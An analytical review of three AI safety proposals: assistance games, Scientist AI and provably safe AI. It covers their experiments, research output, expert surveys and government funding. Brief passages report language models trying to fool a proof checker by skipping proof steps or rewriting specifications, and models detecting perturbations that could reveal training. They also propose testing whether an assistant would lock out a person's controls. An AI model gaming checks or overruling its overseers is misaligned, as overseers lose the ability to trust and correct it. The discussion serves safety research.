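"Safe" here means the system never asserts anything false. A system could meet this definition and still help someone build a weapon by giving accurate instructions. In a later version of the paper, Panigrahy and Sharan replaced "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", which makes the theorem much harder to misread. They also say that the theorem concerns worst cases, and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

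The theorem does not refute Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, because their hardware would not run G without a proof. But it does imply that a verifier that never makes mistakes will reject some harmless programs. This is probably a minor problem in practice, since the programs in the proof refer to the verifier itself, and engineers seeking approval can write simpler ones.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concerns AI that rewrites itself. It concludes that people can check a general AI at a single moment, but that no algorithm can extend that check to every change the AI makes to itself. It also says that limited checks can approve each successive version of an AI that violates the safety requirement throughout. This is a strong argument against relying on a fixed set of tests. A gatekeeper could still reject every change that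 lacks a full proof, though the AI might then improve slowly or not at all. Tegmark and Omohundro would probably accept that, since they wanted control over chips partly to limit how fast AI advances.

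## What experiments on the three proposals have shown

Russell's group has trained an assistant and tested it on people. Tegmark and his collaborators have measured how often language models can write programs that come with proofs. Bengio has described two experiments on Scientist AI, but in late November 2026 LawZero's research page listed no results from either.

### A building assistant in Minecraft

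Earlier experiments on assistance games mostly used small grids in which the person wanted one of about ten things, such as lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero* (2025), by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues including Russell and Dragan, instead used the video game Minecraft, in which players build with blocks. A person and an AI assistant share a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, where both can move around and place or break blocks. The person can see the outline of the house she has to build, but the assistant can't, and there are more than 10^400 possible houses. Both score +1 for each correct change and −1 for each incorrect one, whoever makes it.

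The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it failed. PPO had to learn from the score alone both what the person was building and how to help. An untrained assistant places most blocks wrongly, so early training mostly taught it to leave the blocks alone. The basic version contributed nothing to the house. The best version contributed 7.2%, but only after the researchers added a training signal for placing the right blocks and rewarded the assistant only for its own work. They warn in a footnote that the second change could be dangerous, because such an assistant might gain by stopping the person from working and doing the job itself. It would also no longer be playing an assistance game, since the two players would have different goals.

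AssistanceZero, the method that worked, separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, the game-playing system that Russell had held up as a model for combining neural networks with search. A network reads the history of play and produces four things:

- the assistant's most promising next actions;
- an estimate of the score still to come;
- the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house;
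- a prediction of what the person will do next.

A search program uses these to try out sequences of actions in simulation, and training adjusts the network towards the actions that the search rated highest. Training also improves the network's guesses by comparing them with the real design, which is available from the simulator.

The method copes with so many possible goals by guessing each block separately. With 1,100 positions and ten types of block, the network needs 11,000 probabilities instead of 10^400. This partly answers Shah's objection that nobody can list the possible human goals and give each a probability. It works because a house is made of separate blocks, and it's hard to see how to divide up what people want from a doctor or a government in the same way.

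When AssistanceZero played with a simulated person, it built 27% of the house and cut the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training, so its advantage over PPO didn't come from extra computation during play. In a separate test, a version without memory was no help, which makes sense because the assistant has to infer the goal from a series of the person's actions.

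The assistants' performance depended heavily on which simulated person they trained with. Near-perfect simulated builders finished their houses much faster than real people do, and the assistants that trained with them did worst. Laidlaw and colleagues also recorded five volunteers over 18 sessions and trained simulations to imitate them. These simulations predicted single actions well, but their small errors accumulated. After 20 minutes, the one that predicted best had finished 71% of its house on average, compared with 95% for real people. Adding some search to the imitation raised the figure to 91% and produced the best assistants. These results are a measured example of a problem that critics of assistance games had raised, that everything depends on the machine's account of how people fall short of perfect rationality. They are also mildly encouraging, because 18 sessions were enough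 to build a usable account, at least for Minecraft.

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared their method with others modeled on how companies train AI assistants. One learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's next move, much as a code-completion tool learns from existing programs. A second went on to copy an expert human helper, as chatbots learn from examples of good answers.

| Training method | Share of house built by the assistant | Simulated person's actions |
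|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 245 |
| Predicting builders | 2.3% | 240 |
| Predicting builders, then copying an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| Assistance game | 26.0% | 179 |

The gap is large, but the comparison favours assistance games more than it appears to. The second rival had only nine sessions of expert help to copy, although the researchers tried 540 combinations of settings to get the most out of them, whereas AssistanceZero could practise against a simulator that scored every block. More importantly, no rival used preference training, the method Laidlaw and colleagues hope to replace. They argue that people couldn't sensibly judge single moves, such as whether stepping left was more helpful than going up, and that in language models copying good examples can come close to preference training. Both points are reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show whether assistance games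 do better than what companies actually use.

Sixteen people took part in the human study. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions whose order varied: alone, with the assistant that copied an expert, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert. Nobody told them which assistant they had. They rated the copying assistant 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone.

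Participants particularly liked how the assistant responded to corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the rest. This is a small version of what Russell wants, a machine that treats correction as information about the goal. But this assistant had little incentive to resist correction, and the game has no off switch. The theory predicts problems when an assistant is already confident, and the study did not examine whether such an assistant would let a person overrule it.

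Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how a language model could play an assistance game. Chat messages would be the moves, and written task descriptions would be the hidden goals. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The researchers expect this to discourage deception, because fooling the user would earn nothing if the judge knew the real task. A coding assistant could instead earn its reward by passing tests that the user can't see, giving it a reason to fix bugs the user hadn't noticed.

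They left this big step for future work. In Minecraft, the simulator compares the house with the plan without error. A language model acting as judge would make mistakes, and training would reward the assistant for exploiting them. Preference training has the same problem because human judges make mistakes too.

### Bengio's two tests

Bengio described his two experiments to 80,000 Hours in April 2026. In the first, LawZero would use the tagged data and the new training objective to train models from scratch, each with fewer than about 10 billion weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It would then compare each model with an open one of the same size trained on the same data. Models this small can't compete with the leading ones, but the comparison would be clean because the two models would differ mainly in the ways Bengio proposes.

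The second experiment would fine-tune a large existing model, which means continuing its training for a small fraction of the original cost. LawZero would measure deception throughout, and Bengio hopes it will fall steadily without the model losing any ability.

The loss of ability may be hard to measure. LawZero found that most open models score worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had tuned them too closely to those benchmarks. A lower score could therefore mean that Bengio's objective damages the model, or only that the fine-tuning has undone some of the developers' tuning to the benchmarks. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by fine-tuning a second copy on ordinary text for just as long and comparing the two copies' scores.

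Bengio acknowledges that the second experiment gives up the mathematical guarantee. The theorem's bound, C × R, is useful only if R, the share of dangerous predictors before training, is tiny, and the argument that R is tiny depends on starting from random networks. A pretrained language model isn't random, because it has already learned to imitate people, which Bengio thinks is one way models acquire hidden goals. If one such model in a hundred were dangerous, and training could multiply that share by up to 1,000 (the value of C), the bound would be 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

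Fine-tuning a pretrained model also weakens the argument that the Predictor will understand what it is being asked. In the original design, the training data distinguishes "X" from "someone said X" throughout. A pretrained model has already been trained on much of the internet without those tags, and it might treat the factual form as just another style of writing. If the model had also been trained with reinforcement learning, that training would already have broken the rule against learning from consequences. Bengio suggested starting from a model trained without reinforcement learning.

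Part of the theory would still hold, because the training objective reaches its minimum at the Bayesian posterior wherever training starts. Enough fine-tuning should therefore lead to the same honest predictor if the training process can reach that minimum, but nobody knows how much fine-tuning that would take.

Most of what LawZero has published on Scientist AI is theory or explanation. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gave a non-technical overview in March, and the paper with the theorem followed in July. The one experimental paper on LawZero's research page, also led by Damiano Fornasiere, is about existing language models. He and his colleagues disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion weights at one sentence of a text, by blanking out part of the activity or adding random noise. The models could easily identify the disturbed sentence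 when asked, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to distinguish blanking from noise.

Developers have used this kind of blanking during training, so a model that can detect it might be able to tell when it is in training and behave differently. That would be a good reason to distrust tests of current models, and it supports Bengio's case for an alternative, but the paper doesn't test that alternative. Its methods are those of the empirical agendas.

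The lack of results isn't yet evidence against Scientist AI. Bengio said in April that the work would need a lot of engineering over the next year or two, along with more computing power and staff. LawZero also has to build the software that tags the data.

Bengio and colleagues assume that the factual form keeps its meaning in subjects without verified facts, and LawZero could fairly soon test this with the small models. It could remove every verified fact about chemistry from the training data, leaving only what people had said about it, and then question the model about chemistry in the factual form. If the answers followed the evidence even where a popular belief was wrong, that would support the design. If they followed popular opinion, the Predictor would have the same fault as the language models it is meant to improve on.

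### Programs that come with proofs

Researchers have made much more progress on proving that code meets a specification than on extracting the code from a neural network, which Tegmark's original plan also requires.

After the demonstration with binary addition, Tegmark and his collaborators kept working on extraction. In *Opening the AI black box* (2024), Michaud, Liao and colleagues used interpretability to produce programs from trained networks. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) cites that work and applies programs to attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate one word to others. Explaining one mechanism is useful but falls well short of replacing the whole model with readable code.

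In a more recent talk, Tegmark suggested that this extraction would get easier as AI improved. He pointed out that cats can't write code, while people can write down a modest part of what they know, so perhaps the share of its knowledge that a mind can put into code grows with its intelligence. A very capable network could then do its own extraction. He called this a conjecture and offered no measurements.

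Tegmark had measurements for *vericoding*, his word for having an AI write a program together with a proof that it meets a specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), on which he is the last author, presents 12,504 specifications in three programming languages. One is for a program that adds two binary numbers. The result must contain only 0s and 1s and represent the sum of the inputs. After the model supplies the program and proof, software screens the answer for cheating and a proof checker accepts or rejects it. If the answer fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually up to five attempts in all.

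| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Rust, with the Verus verifier | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

Tegmark quotes the higher figures in his talk without mentioning that they pool nine models. Pooling is fairer than it sounds here, because the proof checker identifies any program that works, so a user can run all nine models and ignore the failures. With ordinary code, the user wouldn't know which of the nine programs to trust.

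The differences between languages come partly from how much work each leaves to the model. Dafny fills in many proof steps automatically. Verus does too, but it also requires the programmer to account for how computers store numbers, including what happens when a number grows too large. In Lean, the model must write more of the proof itself, and the researchers suspect that models were trained on Lean mainly through pure mathematics. Results also depended on the difficulty of the tasks. On a set of tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, the nine models together solved 48% in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus.

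Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and longer solutions failed more often. The widely quoted improvement in Tegmark's talk, from 68% to 96% in about a year, was measured on the easier task of proving things about existing programs. It also compares one model in 2024 with a pool of models in 2025. The best single model in 2025 scored 89%, which is still a rapid improvement.

The screening for cheating caught some attempts. A model could, for example, insert a command that makes the checker accept a step without proof, or rewrite the specification so that any program would pass. So the experiment supports Tegmark and Omohundro's idea of using programs from an untrusted AI, but only if the AI can't alter the specification or make the checker skip steps.

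Bad specifications were a bigger problem. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful answers by hand for each language and source of tasks. Roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that a language model had translated badly from another language. So in about a quarter of these successes, the model had correctly proved something other than what people had meant to ask for. In the binary addition task, for example, if the specification required only that the result contain 0s and 1s, a program that always answered 0 would pass with a valid proof.

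### The forecast about hard proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI advances in theorem proving and interpretability would make building provably safe systems "increasingly routine". The vericoding results alone would cast some doubt on the theorem-proving part of that forecast, since most of the Lean tasks were too hard for all nine models. But those models date from 2025, when other AI systems were already doing far better at mathematical proofs.

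AI systems were already improving quickly at formal theorem proving when the benchmark appeared. The best score on MiniF2F, a standard test of this skill, rose from about 50% in mid-2024 to 99.6% in August 2025, according to Bursuc and colleagues. Seed-Prover, the system that achieved the 99.6%, also proved 78% of a collection of past mathematics olympiad problems and more than half of PutnamBench, a set of problems from a difficult university competition. Together with a geometry program, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

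This supports an essential premise of provably safe AI, that machines can find difficult proofs which people can then check easily. The labour of writing proofs by hand was a strong reason to doubt the plan in 2023 but is a much weaker one now. People had already solved these competition problems, but engineers who need a proof don't usually have to settle an open question either, and they can often simplify the program to make it easier to verify.

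Success in mathematics is much weaker evidence that anyone can write the specifications. The specification of a mathematical problem is nearly finished from the start, because mathematicians have already agreed what the terms mean. Someone still has to translate the problem into Lean and confirm that the translation is faithful, but for many problems an expert can check it by reading a short statement. Mistakes are still possible, because a proof checker that would reject a sign error in a proof won't detect one in the statement of the theorem if the mistaken statement is true.

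A better theorem prover would make the DNA synthesis machine's control software far easier to verify, but it would not help a biosafety board decide which sequences to approve.

AI could also help write specifications, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggested. The vericoding benchmark offers some early evidence, which isn't encouraging. Its developers used language models to translate specifications from one formal language into another, and they generated others automatically from ordinary descriptions and documentation. A language model compared each translation with its source, but bad translations still got through. Newer models would surely do better. But AI systems improved so fast at proofs partly because a program can check millions of attempts without human help. No program can check a specification in the same way, because it has to be compared with what people want.

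The second half of the forecast, about interpretability, has fared worse. Published work on turning networks into programs still covers only small networks or parts of larger ones. This matters less than it would have in 2023, because Omohundro now proposes to leave the network as it is and check only its output. Theorem proving is the advance that matters for that design, and almost everything else depends on the specification.

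### From the results to the claims

Of the three sets of experiments, the vericoding ones are closest to the proposal they are meant to support. They use the same parts as the full plan (a specification, an AI that nobody has to trust and a proof checker) and run on commercial language models. However, the programs are short, and their specifications concern only what happens inside a computer. Tegmark said in his talk that he and his collaborators were verifying the messaging app Signal, a much larger program, but this would not bring them closer to proving anything about an AI's effects on people. A more relevant test would be to give a hostile team a device with a valid safety proof and see whether they could do harm with it while the proof still held.

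AssistanceZero bears less directly on Russell's main claim. It shows that a machine can be more useful if it stays uncertain about the goal and learns by watching the person, a broad idea that even most critics accept. It provides almost no evidence on whether the same uncertainty keeps a machine under human control, which is the disputed part. To test this, researchers could adapt the existing game by giving the assistant an action that locks the person's controls, training it with a mistaken model of how people build, and recording how confident it becomes before it uses the lock. The theory predicts that the assistant will use the lock once it expects to choose better than the person. Either result would be better evidence about safety than a higher score at building houses.

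Bengio's claim is the hardest to support by experiment, because it is about extremely small probabilities. If LawZero put 10,000 questions to a fine-tuned model and found no deception, the true rate for such questions could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, by the usual 95% standard. The theorem is about whole networks, which take much more computation to sample. If LawZero trained 100 small predictors and none was dangerous, that would rule out only a danger rate above about 3%. Both tests could show that the method makes models more honest, which might persuade a company to try it, but neither could come close to confirming that the remaining risk is astronomically small. That part of the case will have to rest on the mathematics and on whether its assumptions hold.

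## Counts of papers and researchers, and surveys of opinion

Because there are so few experiments, the reception of the three proposals is easier to judge by how many people work on them and what other experts think of them. Few people work on any of the three. Expert opinion is harder to measure, because few of the people surveyed gave a view on any of them.

### Papers and staff in 2025

The fullest count is Arb Research's annual review, which covers the year to 30 November 2025. According to its companion page, *Methodology*, the compilers gathered preprints that mentioned "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They used language models for a first sort, then went through the remaining links by hand, assigned them to about 70 lines of research, and asked 50 researchers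 to check the parts they knew best.

| Line of research | Papers and posts listed | Estimated full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance games | 5 | No estimate |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | 5 | 10–100 |
| Scientist AI | 2 | 1–10 |
| Safeguards | 6 | More than 100 |
| Emergent misalignment | 17 | 10–50 |
| Control | 22 | 5–50 |
| Reverse engineering | 33 | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | 44 | 50–100 |

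The last two rows, reverse engineering and sparse coding, are branches of interpretability. Reverse engineering means working out what the parts of a network compute, and sparse coding means splitting the network's internal activity into features that people can recognise. Together they have 77 entries, compared with 12 for the three proposals.

The staff estimates are too wide for exact comparisons. Reverse engineering might have as many staff as Guaranteed Safe AI or twenty times as many. But it has at least ten times as many as Scientist AI, even using the estimates most favorable to Scientist AI.

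Paper counts can badly misrepresent effort. More than 100 people work on safeguards, the classifiers and monitors that companies put around their models, but safeguards have only one more entry than assistance games. The mismatch is larger for preference training, where Arb Research puts the companies' teams at more than 500 people "in some sense" but lists only 16 papers on adjusting models after their initial training. Companies don't publish everything they do, so paper counts probably overstate the three proposals' share of the field.

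The search terms may, however, miss research relevant to provably safe AI. Formal verification is much older than AI safety, and someone who proves things about software has no particular reason to use the phrase "AI safety". The compilers would have missed a paper that didn't use it unless the author was one of their 120 researchers or the paper turned up in another of their sources. They warn that the omission of a paper or person is not strong evidence of irrelevance. But much of this missing research would have existed without Tegmark and Omohundro, so including it would not show that they had influenced anyone.

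Comparing editions of the review doesn't show whether a proposal is gaining support. The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The compilers estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would have taken 300 links to only 360, so most of the increase in 2025 came from their searching harder.

They also changed the categories, which they describe as "less charisma-based and more about solution type". The 2024 edition had separate entries for Tegmark's research group and for Russell's centre. Sorting by type of solution makes the count a better measure of how much work an idea attracts, but it spreads one person's output over several headings. Some papers also appear under more than one heading, so adding up the rows counts them twice. LawZero's staff may also be counted in two rows, because Arb Research lists the organisation under Guaranteed Safe AI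 and Bengio under Scientist AI.

### Who wrote the papers

People outside the proposers' own groups took up the agendas less than the table suggests. One of the two papers under Scientist AI is Bengio and colleagues' own proposal. The other, by Ziming Luo and colleagues, is about the hidden pitfalls of "AI scientist" systems that automate research and seems to have little in common with Bengio's plan beyond the name. That leaves no 2025 paper in which another group developed or tested the proposal. Arb Research also found critiques of Scientist AI "hard to find", but it lists four critics of Guaranteed Safe AI. Its search ended before LawZero published the 2026 theorem, which gave critics a more exact claim to dispute.

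Emergent misalignment is a useful comparison because it was also new in 2025. Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow bad behaviour can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways. By the end of November, Arb Research could list 17 papers and posts on the subject, including one from OpenAI. Much of the difference is probably because emergent misalignment is easier to study. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can repeat the experiment and try a variation, but a full test of Scientist AI requires new software for tagging the data and a model trained from scratch. A low count therefore doesn't show that researchers considered the idea and rejected it, only that few have worked on it.

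The five entries under assistance games are more varied. Two study assistance games by name: AssistanceZero, which Russell co-wrote, and a paper by Scott Emmons and colleagues on games in which the players can't observe everything. Vivek Myers and colleagues keep Russell's aim of a helpful machine but drop the step that defined his method, inferring people's rewards. A fourth paper is about training language-model agents to empower people. The fifth is a general argument about why alignment methods fall short, which Arb Research also lists as a critique of preference training. The heading therefore covers work on AI assistants broadly, and only part of that work is on Russell's mathematics.

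The entries under Guaranteed Safe AI are just as mixed. They are Tegmark's vericoding benchmark, a benchmark for planning by language-model agents, a set of tools for writing and verifying code, a workshop report and a post on one researcher's beliefs about formal methods. None of the titles mentions the harder parts of the 2023 plan, such as a specification of harm or chips that require proofs.

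In 2025 Tegmark, a leading advocate of provable safety, had more papers in the empirical part of the field than in his own. Arb Research names him on at least four papers under reverse engineering and sparse coding, but on only one under Guaranteed Safe AI, the vericoding benchmark. Interpretability was part of his plan for extracting code from networks, though, and one of the four papers explains how language models do addition. Russell also co-wrote a reverse-engineering paper.

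Some of Russell's collaborators have moved further into mainstream work. Arb Research names four people in its category for adjusting models after their initial training, which includes preference training, and two of them are Dragan and Shah. Cassidy Laidlaw, the lead author of AssistanceZero, co-wrote one of the papers listed in that category. These researchers may have brought Russell's way of thinking about human goals into the mainstream, or concluded that the mainstream was the better place to work. Shah's published doubts about applying assistance games to neural networks fit the second explanation better.

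### How 53 experts rated the research areas

Researchers don't necessarily work on what they think is most valuable, so it helps to ask them. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew about. Fifty-three gave ratings between December 2024 and March 2025.

Respondents rated each area from 1 to 5 on two statements. The *importance* statement was that solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The *tractability* statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. They ranked 76 areas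 and left out 29 that had fewer than three ratings on either statement.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
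| 4 | Monitoring language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 7–8 |
| 45 | Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 12 |
| 54 | Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 11 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 6–7 |

The area ranked 45th is closest to the proposals of Bengio, Tegmark and Omohundro. Respondents read a description of it that mentioned world models for safe planning and "guaranteed safe AI with Bayesian oracles". O'Brien and colleagues give the 2024 framework paper and an earlier paper by Bengio as examples. The area's single score therefore covers two quite different proposals. None of the 105 areas is named after assistance games.

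Experts disagreed about verifiable architectures more than about any other area, so the middling average doesn't indicate lukewarm opinion. The published averages and variances are enough to work out roughly how the 12 raters split. Only two sets of whole-number scores fit the importance figures. In both, seven or eight people gave the highest score, three or four gave a 1 or a 2, and nobody chose the neutral 3. On tractability, five gave a 5 and three gave a 1. Most raters therefore thought verifiable architectures would matter a great deal if they worked, while a minority firmly disagreed. There was even less agreement on whether $10 million would achieve anything.

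All 12 doubters had chosen "theoretical foundations and provable safety" as a category that matched their expertise, so they had some familiarity with the subject. O'Brien and colleagues had also first invited researchers whose papers they used as examples, which should have helped the area if this had any effect. The area still ranked highest of the six in its category, ahead of decision theory and formal verification.

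The most surprising result, in the bottom row, is that feature and circuit analysis ranked below formal verification, even though it is close to the interpretability research that dominates Arb Research's list. The difference is less than one point out of 25 and rests on a handful of people, so the order of the two means little. But the result is evidence against using the number of papers on a subject to measure how highly experts think of it. The experts much preferred checking whether interpretability tools work, which ranked 13th. They ranked a version of preference training that uses feedback from AI instead of people 69th.

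With so few raters, one more opinion can change the ranking. Three people gave the top area its perfect score for importance. If a fourth had rated its importance 3, its promise score would have fallen to about 19.1 and it would have dropped from first to joint fourth. The broad pattern is more reliable than any one area's rank, because tests and monitoring fill most of the top places and O'Brien and colleagues also found the strongest agreement on them.

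The definition of tractability probably helped those areas. Two years and $10 million are enough to build a good test for dangerous abilities, but not a new kind of AI or an industry standard for chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions may disadvantage long-term approaches. The ratings also predate most of the recent progress in automated theorem proving, so raters might now rate formal verification as more tractable.

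### Asking for the best direction

Unlike ratings of ideas chosen in advance, an open question shows which ideas come to experts' minds. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*, a study for the research nonprofit FAR AI, and asked which research direction or other activity would reduce existential risk the most. Six favoured reverse-engineering neural networks, although two others spoke against it. Four favoured testing models from the outside, and four wanted research to help govern AI. None of the three proposals is among the directions McLean reports.

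The dates explain much of two proposals' absence from the interviews. Bengio had not yet published Scientist AI, and Tegmark and Omohundro's manifesto came out while the interviews were under way. Assistance games had been available for seven years, so their absence is more telling. Even David Krueger, whom Arb Research names under assistance games, talked instead about research that would show policymakers why they needed to govern AI. Still, an interviewee who doesn't mention an idea may think well of it, and McLean warns against treating silence as disagreement. He chose people partly for their seniority and partly because they were easy to reach, and nobody from MIRI was available.

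The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. Seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to resemble current language models, and four expected something quite different. Two of the seven would have concentrated on language models even without that expectation, because researchers can study how those models might go wrong but can't study a system nobody has invented. On that view, even a correct theoretical proposal could be a poor use of a researcher's time.

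Nine of the 17 thought the field had relied too much on abstract arguments about AI risk, and four made a similar complaint about the field's research. Adrià Garriga-Alonso said that past projects based only on theory had not worked well and that he expected the same of current ones. He was referring to theorists other than Russell and Bengio, but anyone who shared his general view would need a strong reason to exempt them. Evan Hubinger, whom Arb Research later listed among Anthropic's safety researchers, defended the older theory as the best work available at the time, but said the best research was now empirical. This judgement about timing applies to assistance games as much as to the work he defended.

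By 2026, some of the field's leaders were less concerned with technical research of any kind. In February, before a meeting on existential risk, 58 of those attending chose up to three areas that most needed more resources. Advocacy and government policy were among the most popular choices, while technical safety research came tenth of 14, chosen by 15%. Because the question was about extra resources, some may have thought technical research valuable but already well supported. The question also didn't distinguish between technical agendas, so we can't tell from it what they thought of assistance games or proofs. Many of those attending already shared a similar outlook.

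### How an international report cites the proposals

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) cites all four scientists, for various reasons. The report followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026 and sets out what more than 100 contributors from 13 countries thought researchers should work on. It divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release, and making society more resilient.

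Some of its citations are unrelated to the proposals. Casper and Mindermann cite Omohundro's paper on basic drives and a 2019 work by Russell in a passage about AI systems that sabotage their overseers. They cite Bengio on loss of control, and Tegmark for interpretability research on whether a model's internal activity reveals what it treats as true.

Other citations do concern the proposals, but they are brief. The report recommends assistance games as a way for AI systems to learn goals that users have not fully specified, citing the original 2016 paper. It then notes the unsolved problem that people's preferences can be incomplete or can change, which makes it hard to say what their true goals are. The passage keeps the broad idea that a machine should find out what people want, but does not mention the off switch.

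Provably safe AI has its own short section in the report, on measuring and proving safety properties. Casper and Mindermann cite the 2024 framework paper and work by Tegmark's collaborators on turning trained networks into programs. They compare the possible benefits to the safety standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors. But they say that these methods are neither common nor practical for the most advanced systems, and that nobody can yet use them to give strong assurances about how such systems will behave. The report's sections on specifying, designing and formally verifying AI systems do not name Scientist AI.

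The executive summary lists these priorities as critical after the past year's developments: preventing and withstanding misuse, making models with downloadable weights safer, and finding tests and controls that still work when an AI resists oversight. Most of this work is research on existing systems, in line with the expert survey. None of the three proposals is among these priorities.

Russell, Bengio and Tegmark sat on the report's 14-member steering committee. The contributors included people from LawZero and Russell's centre, and staff of Tegmark's Future of Life Institute helped to coordinate the writing. A mention in the report is therefore weak evidence that outsiders had taken up the proposals. The report's criticism is more convincing, because all three men had helped to write the framework paper that the report described as impractical for today's most advanced systems.

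## What funders and laboratories did with the proposals

Hardly anyone outside Bengio's group worked on Scientist AI in 2025, yet in September 2026 two governments promised it up to C$300 million. Provably safe AI seemed to be losing support, because by then ARIA, the British research agency with a £59 million programme on the subject, had cancelled two planned funding rounds. The funders' stated reasons are a better guide to what they thought of the ideas than the amounts alone.

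### Government money for LawZero

LawZero started in June 2025 with about US$30 million from donors, including the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. The Gates Foundation then gave an undisclosed sum for new benchmarks and algorithms, raising the total above US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. The total was still about US$35 million in April 2026, when Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he was negotiating with governments for much more.

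The negotiations had been under way for some time. In February, Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI in Munich and launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) describes as cooperation among trusted partners on advanced technologies. The same month, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* adds that LawZero could not yet say how much it was asking for. The two countries announced the money on 16 September. Many headlines put it at C$300 million, but LawZero (2026) said "up to" that amount. In October Bengio wrote of "more than $200 million", about the same sum in US dollars, and of a plan to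 secure billions more.

Riehl (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that LawZero will spend the money on a larger research team, an office in Berlin and its own computing infrastructure in Canada, built with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. LawZero had roughly 40 staff when The Logic visited. Sam Ramadori, who runs it with Bengio, could see the staff growing to 100 within a year and eventually to well over 300.

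This funding should be enough for the small-scale experiments that LawZero has planned. In April, Bengio said that hundreds of millions would be "peanuts" compared with the companies' budgets but enough for a proof of concept. Training a full-scale model from scratch, which his mathematical guarantee requires, would cost billions.

The timing suggests that the governments didn't rely much on other researchers' opinion of whether Scientist AI was likely to work. The Canadian government signed its letter of intent about five months before LawZero published its theorem, and by late November LawZero had listed no results from its two main experiments. Officials may have seen unpublished work, but outside experts had very little to assess. By the time the funding arrived, the theorem was out, and Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) was presenting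 it to business readers as a formal safety case for an AI that would watch and block the models they already used.

Solomon gave national reasons for the commitment, calling Scientist AI a "homegrown" innovation that would strengthen Canada's "sovereign AI capacity" and help ensure that people build AI safely "on Canadian terms". Most of that would apply equally to any good AI laboratory in Montreal, and a minister can sensibly fund a national research centre without a view on how rare dangerous predictors are. The commitment is therefore good evidence that two governments wanted a safer alternative to American and Chinese models and trusted Bengio's organisation to look for one, but weak evidence about the proposal's technical merits.

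The government funding also changes who LawZero depends on. LawZero has said that it chose to be a non-profit partly to insulate itself from market and government pressures. If the whole sum arrives, governments will have provided roughly six times as much as philanthropists had by the spring. Having two governments as funders offers some protection and fits Bengio's politics. He told 80,000 Hours that he would like a coalition of governments to fund the most advanced AI, so that no single government or company could control it.

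None of this shows yet that other researchers have adopted the agenda, because the new staff will work for the scientist who proposed it. LawZero could still make the small effort of 2025 several times larger without persuading anyone else in the field.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was not independent uptake either, because its first director, David Dalrymple, was lead author on the 2024 framework paper. Outside teams did the research, but ARIA paid them. The programme is informative because the people who cut it back believed in the approach and explained their decision.

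Dalrymple's original design had three parts that depended on one another.

| Part | Original plan | What ARIA did |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Software for writing world models, specifications and proofs | Expanded it |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit to develop AI that could use the tools | Cancelled it in November 2025 |
| Applications | A "gatekeeper" AI for energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications | Dropped the next round and moved the focus to cybersecurity |

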